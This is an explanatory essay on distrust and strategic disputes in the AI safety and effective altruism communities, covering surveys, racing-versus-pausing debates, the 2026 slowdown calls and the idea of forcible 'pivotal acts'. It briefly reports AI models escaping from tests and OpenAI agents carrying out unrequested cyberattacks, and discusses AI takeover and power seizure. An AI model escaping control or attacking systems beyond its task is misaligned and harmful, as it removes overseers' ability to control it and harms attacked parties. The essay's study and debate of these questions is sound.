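# Distrust and strategic disagreement in the AI safety and effective altruism communities

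## The community, its organisations and what trust means here

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of them take seriously the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, could escape human control and cause human extinction. They disagree about what to do, and some have come to distrust one another's judgement or honesty. Much of the field's money and many of its people come from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalists, so these disputes also divide those movements.

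### Who the groups are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. An AFP explainer, published in The Standard of Hong Kong in October 2026, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. The movement at first focused on charity for the very poor. In 2007 two finance workers, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell to compare charities by their results, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement took up AI later, after leading members had begun to give moral weight to people not yet born, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

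Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, found AI risk level with global health and poverty at the top of respondents' priorities. The study drew on about 1,850 responses to the movement's regular survey, and around 70% of respondents called each cause a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than less engaged ones did, so the people a newcomer meets in EA offices probably lean further towards AI than the membership as a whole. The EA careers group 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, as its web programme director writes in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*.

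The rationalists are the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009. Its centre is Berkeley, California. Members try to notice their own biases and to put probabilities on their beliefs. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the group to a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians, where the young Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2001 he was asking how anyone could design such a machine to be benevolent. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. In 2010 he introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor who gave them their first major funding.

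A poll of LessWrong users gives some indication of how far the two movements overlap. Screwtape, a pseudonymous rationalist meetup organiser, ran it in the winter of 2024–25, and it is one of many listed on LessWrong's *Surveys* page. About 26% of respondents counted themselves effective altruists, another 31% chose "sorta", and 43% said no. For AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, 24% said yes and 29% "sorta".

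People who read the same material can also end up on opposite sides. Justen writes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group in an earlier job. By September 2026, Brockman was one of the founders of a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

### The organisations

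A few small nonprofits in and around Berkeley come up often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, worked for most of its history on the theory of how to make AI safe. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they turned to policy and warning the public. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI and runs workshops on clear thinking. Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, studied psychology and was part of the same social scene. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the LessWrong website and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley.

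On the EA side, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, runs the movement's main conferences and its online forum. The main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its leaders were initially sceptical about AI risk, and in 2012 Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016, and Justen estimates that it has since spent more than $530 million on the cause.

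Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly to guard against dangerous AI, and it later made ChatGPT. Seven of its senior staff left and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reportedly did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Both are now frontier companies, meaning they build the most capable AI models. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of such models by treaty until someone can show how to make them safe.

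### Disagreement, judgement and motive

People can disagree about strategy and still trust each other completely. Suppose one researcher thinks a careful company at the front of the field can do safety work nobody else can, while another thinks every such company only speeds up the race. If each regards the other as honest and sensible, they disagree without distrust, and new evidence might settle the question.

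Trust in judgement is the belief that someone will choose well, given their aims. The second researcher might accept that Anthropic's founders sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, and still expect them to talk themselves into building a model they shouldn't. Trust in motive is the belief that someone's real aims are the ones they state. The researcher loses this trust after deciding that the safety talk is a cover for wanting money or power. Opinions of Anthropic vary widely. Many people around Open Philanthropy, in Justen's account, see it as a "cautious actor" that may avert disaster, and some around Yudkowsky see it as a hypocrite.

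It matters whether people distrust someone's judgement or their motives, because the remedies differ. A record of good forecasts may restore faith in someone's judgement, but it will do little to reassure a person who thinks the forecaster is lying about their goals. Binding promises and open accounts can help with suspicion about motives, but they don't improve anyone's judgement.

Accusers often leave it unclear whether they mean poor judgement or bad motives. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase that fits a sincere but reckless leader as well as a cynical one. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing that the risks warranted a slowdown. The two can also be hard to separate, because someone whose salary, shares and friendships all depend on a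 company may honestly come to believe that it is doing right. A critic could call that poor judgement or a compromised motive, and the person concerned may not know which it is either.

### Why trust carries so much weight

Economists and chemists distrust their colleagues too, but in most fields a colleague's bad decision wastes a grant. Someone who believes that one careless training run could cause human extinction will see a colleague's bad decision as a threat to their own life and their children's, which makes it hard to show the patience that colleagues ordinarily show each other.

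Results are also hard to check. A malaria charity can estimate how many deaths it prevented, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that did not happen, and if none ever does, both the people who worried and the sceptics will feel vindicated. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 EAs for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). The alignment researchers' free-text answers included worries that the field lacked objective measures of research impact and ways to correct itself, and that it was small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. AE Studio used a language model to condense these answers, so there is no count of how many people made each complaint. When people can't judge the work, they judge the researcher instead, but most of the alignment group had a short track record,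 with only about 40% having spent two years or more in the field.

The workers also know each other well. In Screwtape's poll, 34 of 268 respondents had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, and 24 of 267 had had a romantic relationship with someone they met there. The respondents were website users scattered over many countries, and ties are probably much closer among full-time staff in Berkeley. Leaders have close ties too. Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, and joined the company himself in January 2025. Someone who falls out with others in this community can lose a job, a home and many of their friends, so people have good reason to keep doubts private. Others may then suspect them of hiding something.

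### The evidence and its limits

Most of what anyone knows about distrust in these communities comes from surveys of volunteers, from memoirs, and from forum posts and press reports.

Nobody has a membership list for EA or the rationalist community, so surveys of them can't be weighted to match the true population, as polls of the American public can be weighted to match the census. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, tried a partial remedy in *Demographics*. It sorted respondents by the link that had brought them to the questionnaire and compared their ages, incomes and preferred causes. This can expose a skewed source of answers, but it gives no information about people who never answered. Turnout also varies widely, with the LessWrong survey drawing 3,083 people in 2016 and 279 in 2024.

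Samples shrink further when the questions are about a sensitive subject. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, the EA Survey included optional questions about the collapse. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 were willing to answer them, as the survey team reported in the comments on *FTX community response survey results*. It isn't known whether the other 2,555 were indifferent, tired or too upset, and the answer would change how to read the results.

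Surveys of volunteers can also give conflicting results. The EAs who answered AE Studio's survey, recruited almost entirely through forum posts, found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. A researcher on the EA Survey objected in the comments that AI risk ranked near the top in much larger samples, and higher still among the most engaged EAs. The wording may explain part of the gap, since people can call a cause promising without wanting it to get the most resources. Neither survey used a random sample, so neither reliably shows what the whole movement thinks. The EA Survey is still the better guide to EA priorities because it is larger and breaks down its results by engagement.

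Memoirs can show things a questionnaire can't, such as how a particular suspicion formed and how it affected a person over several months. Their typical weakness is selection. People who spent a pleasant, forgettable weekend at a CFAR workshop don't write long accounts of it, and those who do write often do so years later, about the worst period of their lives. If others confirm the account, a memoir can establish that something happened, but not how often such things happen.

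Insiders can also misjudge what their own community believes. AE Studio asked survey respondents for their own views and for predictions of their community's views. The EAs expected other EAs to rank AI risk among the most promising causes, but as a group they did not. The alignment researchers expected their colleagues to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but the colleagues generally didn't. So a memoirist's claim that everybody at an organisation believed something is good evidence of how the place felt to the writer, but weaker evidence of what everybody believed.

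People accused in forum posts often reply underneath within hours, so readers can compare the two accounts. But the commenters tend to know one another, some use pseudonyms, and some have jobs at stake. Journalists are more distant from the community and have editors, though they favour dramatic cases and sometimes blur the distinctions between groups. Texas Public Radio associates Yudkowsky with effective altruism, though most accounts call him a rationalist, and describes MIRI by its mathematical work, which is no longer MIRI's priority. Independence is also a matter of degree. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, which is a party to some of the disputes in the guide.

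### Separating distrust from its surroundings

Even a perfect sample would leave the harder problem of working out cause and effect. If a survey found that people who distrust their colleagues also sleep badly, the distrust might be keeping them awake, bad sleep might be making them suspicious, or something else might be causing both. A person who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has reason to lie awake, and the same fear makes the staff of an AI company look sinister. A researcher on a six-month grant worries about the rent and also about whether the funder favours its friends. In both cases, the distrust itself may not have caused any harm.

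Temperament may also explain some of the distrust. Both of AE Studio's samples scored above the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions readily and strongly. This was the largest personality difference it reported. AE Studio suggests that this sensitivity may help draw people to these causes. If so, some of them would have been anxious, and perhaps wary of their colleagues, in any line of work. The comparison is rough because it compares forum volunteers with a general sample from another study.

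A memoirist who blames an organisation for a breakdown has the same difficulty separating causes, and has only one case to go on. Separating them would take a study that followed the same people for years, or one that compared people who are equally afraid of AI but trust those around them to different degrees. AE Studio's questionnaire and the LessWrong poll each surveyed people at a single point in time, so they can show that distress and distrust occur together but not which came first.

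## How shared goals lead to opposed strategies and suspicion

Two people can want to prevent an AI catastrophe and each believe the other is making one more likely, because the main plans undermine each other. If campaigners persuade the most worried employees to leave an AI company, the company loses the people most likely to insist on safety. A safety-minded company that keeps building stronger models gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

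### Building carefully or stopping the race

The largest dispute is over whether people who fear advanced AI should help to build it. Those in favour usually believe that somebody will build it anyway, so they would rather have a careful company at the front, where it can study the strongest models and influence competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way between staying out, which would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and building too fast, which would be reckless. He writes that the company set out to show that caution can also be profitable.

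Opponents answer that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a careful builder ends in the same disaster as a careless one. A strong new competitor also speeds everyone up. Luisa Rodriguez explains in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

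Good intentions therefore don't reassure these critics much. Coxon, who according to PBS spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, granted that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well. But Coxon complained that they are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026), believing that no rival would be as responsible.

The builders reply that if the responsible companies quit, the race will go on without them. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check on the others.

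In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, coined the acronym "SURA" for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By Alexander's definition, its supporters hold that companies that take the risk seriously must stop even if others continue, that their employees should quit whatever their role, and that countries should restrict AI even if their rivals don't. Alexander opposes this position. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

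As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander supports working for a global pause, "Plan A", but expects it to fail. Alexander thinks much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on "Plan C", getting through without a pause, which will go better if people inside the leading companies understand the danger. He thinks telling those people to leave damages Plan C without helping Plan A. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But a few more resignations would have a different effect from everyone leaving. Mowshowitz thinks public resignations clearly raise the alarm, and that moderate versions of SURA probably help both plans.

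This stems from a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. On Habryka's estimate, safety researchers who stay at a frontier company are helping to build something that kills everyone, while on Alexander's, those who quit may be abandoning work that would have prevented this.

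### Quiet influence or public pressure

Advocates also disagree about whom to persuade. For years most of them talked to researchers, executives and officials rather than the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with results including transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Those results proved fragile under the Trump administration.

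Early advocates also had reason to avoid publicity, because it might start the race they feared. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, concedes that they weren't paranoid, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

People who favour public pressure tend to see the inside game as a small group deciding everyone's future in private. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, attacked the hope of solving alignment through "elite shady back-room deals" in an interview for McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Daniel Filan, a researcher whom McLean also interviewed, pointed out that environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside, while people worried about AI mostly go to work for the companies causing the problem. Filan thought there had to be some balance between the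 two.

Insiders worry that pressure from campaigners will make the cause look extreme and turn it into a partisan issue where nothing gets done. Some also think campaigners wreck useful compromises. Evan Hubinger told McLean that Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, had handled its outreach badly by opposing sensible proposals because they didn't go far enough. One of those proposals was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models grow more capable. David Krueger, by contrast, thought the community was too timid and that blunt talk of AI taking over gets people's attention and makes the concern clear.

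The argument was still going in November 2026, when Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* described colleagues who treat the public like a "wild and crazy god" that one could awaken. Grace thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous. Many of the same people worry about over-regulation, but Grace thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny next to the harm from too little.

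Protesters don't always ask AI companies to stop unilaterally. In March 2026 a protest outside AI company offices in San Francisco asked the companies to promise to pause if every other company did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Alexander called the request reasonable but more likely to raise awareness than to succeed. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already agreed informally to something similar, so the organisers left DeepMind off their route. Anthropic had expressed interest without committing.

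Bargaining with politicians raises the same tension. In late 2025, safety advocates argued over whether to make a deal on federal preemption, which would let national law override the states' AI laws. Commentators Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged them to consider one. Transformer, the newsletter that reported the debate, took the other side in its headline, *A deal not worth making*.

### Extinction risk alone or a broad coalition

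Even people who want a public campaign disagree about its subject. Leicht, a prominent sceptic of a mass movement, told Transformer that a movement built on everyone's worries about AI would end up dropping the issue of extinction. The demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, often make poor policy. Leicht thinks that the safety community's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

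Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the political group Humans First, calls this outlook "anti-politics". McCoy thinks Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. John Sherman, a video producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about the risk of extinction but wants to approach the issue by "side roads", through parents worried about chatbots or neighbours fighting a data centre.

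A 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy and Sherman take this to mean that extinction risk needs allies to get onto the agenda. Leicht could use the same result to argue that those allies will drop it at the first compromise.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave some evidence that the popular anger is real and can win elections. Voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new ones in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts, according to *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group. A campaign fund supporting candidates who favour AI regulation won all six races it entered. But the Center also warned that the restrictions may do little to prevent catastrophe, because developers can build in other states or countries and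 can improve models without more computing power. This warning fits Leicht's worry fairly well.

Tone is another source of conflict. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that a public that understood the risk would reasonably want AI shut down. A petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 gave people on both sides more reason to worry about how outsiders hear such talk.

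Some supporters of a broad coalition suspect that the narrow focus reflects whose lives the community cares about. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people making videos about AI safety, grew up in India and told Transformer that a group without brown people in it can't produce a solution that benefits them. A strategist may see extinction as the one harm that includes everybody, but prioritising it can look like indifference to someone already losing work to AI.

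### From doubting a plan to doubting a person

None of this has to make anyone doubt a colleague's honesty, but when doubt develops, it tends to do so gradually. A campaigner decides that joining the race is a terrible idea and, after going over the reasons for years, thinks any intelligent person who cared would find them obvious. Then an intelligent person who claims to care takes a job at Anthropic. The campaigner can no longer easily explain the disagreement as ignorance, and so considers what else the person gets from the job, such as a large salary and a feeling of importance. After that, the person's arguments sound like excuses, and further argument makes things worse.

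The same process can lead a company researcher to conclude that protesters care more about attention than results. Moral language speeds up this process. Mowshowitz writes that helping to build something that might kill everyone seems "deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of the consequences, though he adds that some people might still decide to do it. Anyone who accepts that description will find it hard to keep thinking of the builders as merely mistaken.

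Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same act, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ann and Ben both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the founders of a new AI company are self-interested and a 90% chance that they sincerely want to prevent catastrophe. Both also think there is a 90% chance that self-interested founders would join the race. They differ only about sincere founders. Ann thinks joining is a sensible strategy, so she puts the chance that sincere founders would join at 70%. Ben thinks it's a bad strategy and puts the chance at 20%.

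The founders join. Bayes' rule gives the probability that Ann and Ben should now assign to self-interest:

P(self-interested, given that they joined) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × *q*)

Here *q* is the probability that sincere founders would join. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, self-interested people run 100, and 90 of those join. Of the 900 sincere ones, Ann expects 630 to join and Ben expects 180. When a company joins, Ann's suspicion that its founders are self-interested therefore rises from 10% to 90 in 720, or 12.5%. Ben's rises to 90 in 270, about 33%. They began with the same opinion of the founders' characters, and neither made an arithmetic error.

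The gap grows with repetition. Suppose the founders then refuse to sign a call for a ban. Assume also that Ann and Ben give this the same probabilities as before, and that the two acts are otherwise unrelated. Ann now puts the chance that the founders are frauds at about 16%, and Ben puts it at 69%, though he has never caught them in a lie.

Ben's 20% may well be wrong. It should be the chance that sincere founders would join given what *they* believe about AI, but Ben could easily substitute what Ben would do in their place. If Ben learned that many sincere people think alignment is manageable and raised the figure to 70%, the suspicion after the first act would drop from 33% to 12.5%, though the founders had done nothing new. People in this field sometimes misjudge one another's views, as alignment researchers did in AE Studio's survey.

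Ben might also be right. If sincere people seldom join races they think are deadly, joining one is good evidence against sincerity. The example also leaves out founders who are sincere but foolish, and a critic who forgets them will tend to mistake bad judgement for bad motives.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked readers of LessWrong which of two camps in the safety community they belonged to. "Camp A" wants to race to superintelligence safely, because its members think that competition makes superintelligence inevitable and that their own company or country should therefore get there first. "Camp B" opposes any race. Tegmark argued that vague talk of shared concern had hidden this difference. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement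 on extinction risk, but no chief executive of a US frontier company accepted an invitation to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now.

Some people who replied objected that asking others to choose a side would create the sides. Someone with a mixed view would have to join a team, and might then start to defend its whole position. Tegmark's defenders thought that the two groups were trying to do different things with very different results, and that pretending otherwise could get people killed.

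*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which appeared within days and was written by a self-described pessimist about alignment, divides the field another way. Plan 1 is to get an international agreement to stop the race, and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. The plans needn't conflict, since someone working on Plan 2 can still say in public that Plan 1 would be safer. The author argues that extra effort on Plan 1 may be worth more, even to people who doubt it will succeed, because far more money goes to Plan 2.

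Many people on Plan 2 stay silent about Plan 1. To explain this, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divides them into "Type 2" people, who sincerely want to help, and "Type 3" people, who want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first. In its account, Type 2 people work among Type 3 people and pick up their reluctance to discuss Plan 1. The paper presents the types as a spectrum and is meant to discourage polarisation, but it still creates a class of people whose reasons readers may disregard, even though nobody can tell from outside which type a given researcher is.

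In the comments underneath, one commenter listed ten biases that might draw people to Plan 2, including a desire for wealth, a wish not to look weird in front of friends and an inability to do nothing. Another thought it wasn't "a respectable position" for people treated as experts to believe safe AI is achievable unless they publicly defended that belief against strong critics. The first commenter knew people who had followed the whole argument and sincerely didn't accept it. The commenter wrote that such conversations go badly because one person correctly detects some wishful thinking in the other, who correctly feels that it is irrelevant to the point at issue.

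The same commenter listed the points on which sincere doubters disagree. They think AI that accepts human correction may be easier to build than pessimists say, or they doubt that AI will improve itself very suddenly. Some expect that even a slightly kind AI would leave humanity alive. They also worry that a pause could become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy, and some think governments will agree to one only after a frightening demonstration. People can disagree in good faith about each of these points, so believing in Plan 2 is poor evidence of a bad motive.

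NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the different factions, also describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Meeting in person may ease suspicion. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic held that autumn in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, where a software company researcher who supports a slower race sat on a blanket with a protester who wants a complete stop. They flatly disagreed about whether safety is an engineering problem. Only a couple of dozen people came, however, and those unwilling to sit with an opponent presumably stayed at home.

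### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

An older study suggests that dividing the community into two camps would leave out much of the variety in its members' views. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about what would happen, what the community should do and what mistakes it had made. McLean chose them for their seniority and their varied opinions and backgrounds, but also because they were easy to reach. There was no consensus about the mistakes, although some complaints came up repeatedly.

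| Perceived mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the big AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

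The numbers are minimums because McLean didn't raise every topic with every person. Five interviewees thought the existence of the three companies was probably a bad thing, but the other twelve didn't necessarily approve of it. One interviewee spoke in favour of a pause. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. People who share its outlook would probably have been more favourable to theory and more critical of the companies.

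Some interviewees also held views from more than one camp. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might be good on balance because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention to AI, but he also complained that the movement had underestimated government. A few interviewees had moved from criticising strategy to questioning motives. Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that people favoured technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued more cautiously that outsiders can't easily trust stated motives when acting on them looks the same as seeking power.

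The interviews are now history. They took place when a pause was still a fringe demand among people who ran AI companies.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Earlier in 2026, Amodei was still calling the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, but by summer the mood had changed. AI models had escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported on an open letter asking for control over the pace of development.

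Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a worldwide arrangement. Training would continue throughout. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

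Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed that a slowdown was needed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said each company should ensure its own safety, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted no new laws. Among the slowdown's supporters, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate, while Altman thought the safety work didn't need to wait for one.

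These calls did not fit the division Tegmark had drawn. Several of the executives who had declined to sign a statement against superintelligence now wanted to go slower, and the loudest opposition came from other parts of the industry. Hardly anyone in the safety community still had to argue that slowing down was a respectable idea. The debate moved to how much to slow down, whether to act before rivals did, and whether the executives meant it.

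Some people questioned Amodei's motives almost at once. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, was among them. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that bound everybody could protect a company already near the front, though it could also seriously harm that company. Either a sincere leader or a calculating one might have written the essay, so the essay alone is weak evidence of his motives. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic also promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. That promise is better evidence, provided the evaluators can report what they find.

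Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay on the subject, published on 30 November. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it can without losing, which is fairly close to what the careful builders say they are already doing.

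## Fear of who would hold power if a plan succeeded

Campaigners and company researchers who distrust one another over strategy mostly expect the other side's plan to fail, but a plan can also frighten allies because it might succeed. Whoever first controls a safe superintelligence could become more powerful than any government and could stop everyone else from building one. People who agree completely about the danger of AI may still not want a particular person or company to have that power.

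People sometimes fear that power would go to one person, such as a founder with most of the votes in a company, or to a group, such as one laboratory or the whole AI safety community. They also fear that AI systems, even well-behaved ones, will end up in charge because humans let them make more and more of the important decisions. Relieving one of these fears can make another worse. For example, an AI that obeys every order won't seize power for itself, but it will help its owner seize power if told to.

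Dean Ball, one of the commentators who urged safety advocates to consider a deal on state AI laws, now leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies can survive advanced AI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, which gives Ball's own views, not the company's, Ball points out that rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers and workers, who could refuse to fight or pay taxes. If robots do the fighting and data centres produce the revenue, a few people might be able to rule without anyone else's consent.

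### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single decisive action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. In most versions, the people who take it use their own advanced AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-founded CFAR, criticised the idea in April 2022 in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He was writing about forcible acts, which he took to include hacking into competitors' computers, destroying their hardware, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns against them, and threatening them until they shut down.

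At EA and rationalist events, Critch had heard people say that an AI company should melt all the world's chip factories as soon as it had the means. Some admitted when pressed that they were exaggerating, but at least a dozen were serious about shutting rivals down by force. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has described a roughly similar plan there. Critch didn't think most people in either movement agreed, and the successful AI companies he talked to did not. His recollections of these conversations establish that the idea had serious supporters, but not how many.

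Critch sets out the supporters' argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three steps. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with human values extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually, and it will kill everyone.
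3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the computer hardware of all the other projects, for example with drones or microscopic machines.

Critch accepts the first step. He would accept the second if it said "the world lets" instead of "the group lets", but then the argument would show only that somebody has to stop the dangerous projects, not that the group with the AGI has to do it. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have some emergency means of disabling AI hardware, such as a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a state builds one recklessly, but he objects to AI developers planning and building it.

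Critch also thinks a group can do a lot of harm just by intending to shut down its rivals. He predicts that such a group will get on badly with other institutions, because staff who see the rest of the world as an adversary can't easily collaborate in good faith. He also expects distrust to spread inside the group. As it grows and people come and go, the sense of "us" weakens, and a recruit who questions the plan may look like someone who will betray it. If the group builds something powerful, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can interfere, and may do something rash. Critch adds that departing employees will tell other companies about the plan, and staff there may then fear for their physical safety and race harder. He bases these predictions on reasoning and doesn't describe a group that had tried this.

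A commenter who agreed about the downsides of aggressive plans still thought Critch had misread the people who favour them. Those supporters imagine a world like that of 2022, where they worry about extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the UN care. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, supporters of pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about whether evidence will persuade governments, not because they have made a logical error. They could point out that governments hadn't banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though people know what a plague is and why to fear it.

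A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that pessimism. Suppose governments have a 30% chance of stopping dangerous AI in time, and that if they fail, a secret group has a 10% chance of doing it by force. If the group's plan doesn't affect the governments' chance, it raises humanity's chances from 30% to 37%, because a tenth of the remaining 70% is 7%. But rumours of the plan might make everyone less willing to cooperate. If that cut the governments' chance to 20%, the total would be 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%, which is lower than the 30% without the group.

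A pessimist who gives governments only a 2% chance gets a different result. Even if the plan halves that chance, the total rises from 2% to nearly 11%. So the pessimist sees a duty to carry out a plan that the more hopeful person sees as sabotage. Neither calculation includes the possibility that the forcible act itself causes a catastrophe, which Critch also worried about.

Events since 2022 partly support Critch's view. The AI escapes and cyberattacks of 2026 helped persuade the heads of several frontier companies to ask for a slowdown, the sort of effect he expected from demonstrations. But governments still haven't made an international agreement to stop, so the pessimists have not been proved wrong.

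Another commenter asked why Critch accepted even the amended second step. The commenter suggested that a leading project with a safe AI might protect people by gentler means, such as producing vaccines against new viruses, deterring attackers or helping rivals reach agreements, but conceded that a careful project might fall behind careless ones because safety takes time and money.

Supporters of a pivotal act don't necessarily want to rule the world afterwards. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a 2022 post, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, that nobody should use such power to impose their own values on everyone else. Many people who dread a pivotal act would welcome that commitment, but they would have to trust that the winners meant it and would still mean it when nobody could stop them.

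### The OpenAI founders' emails
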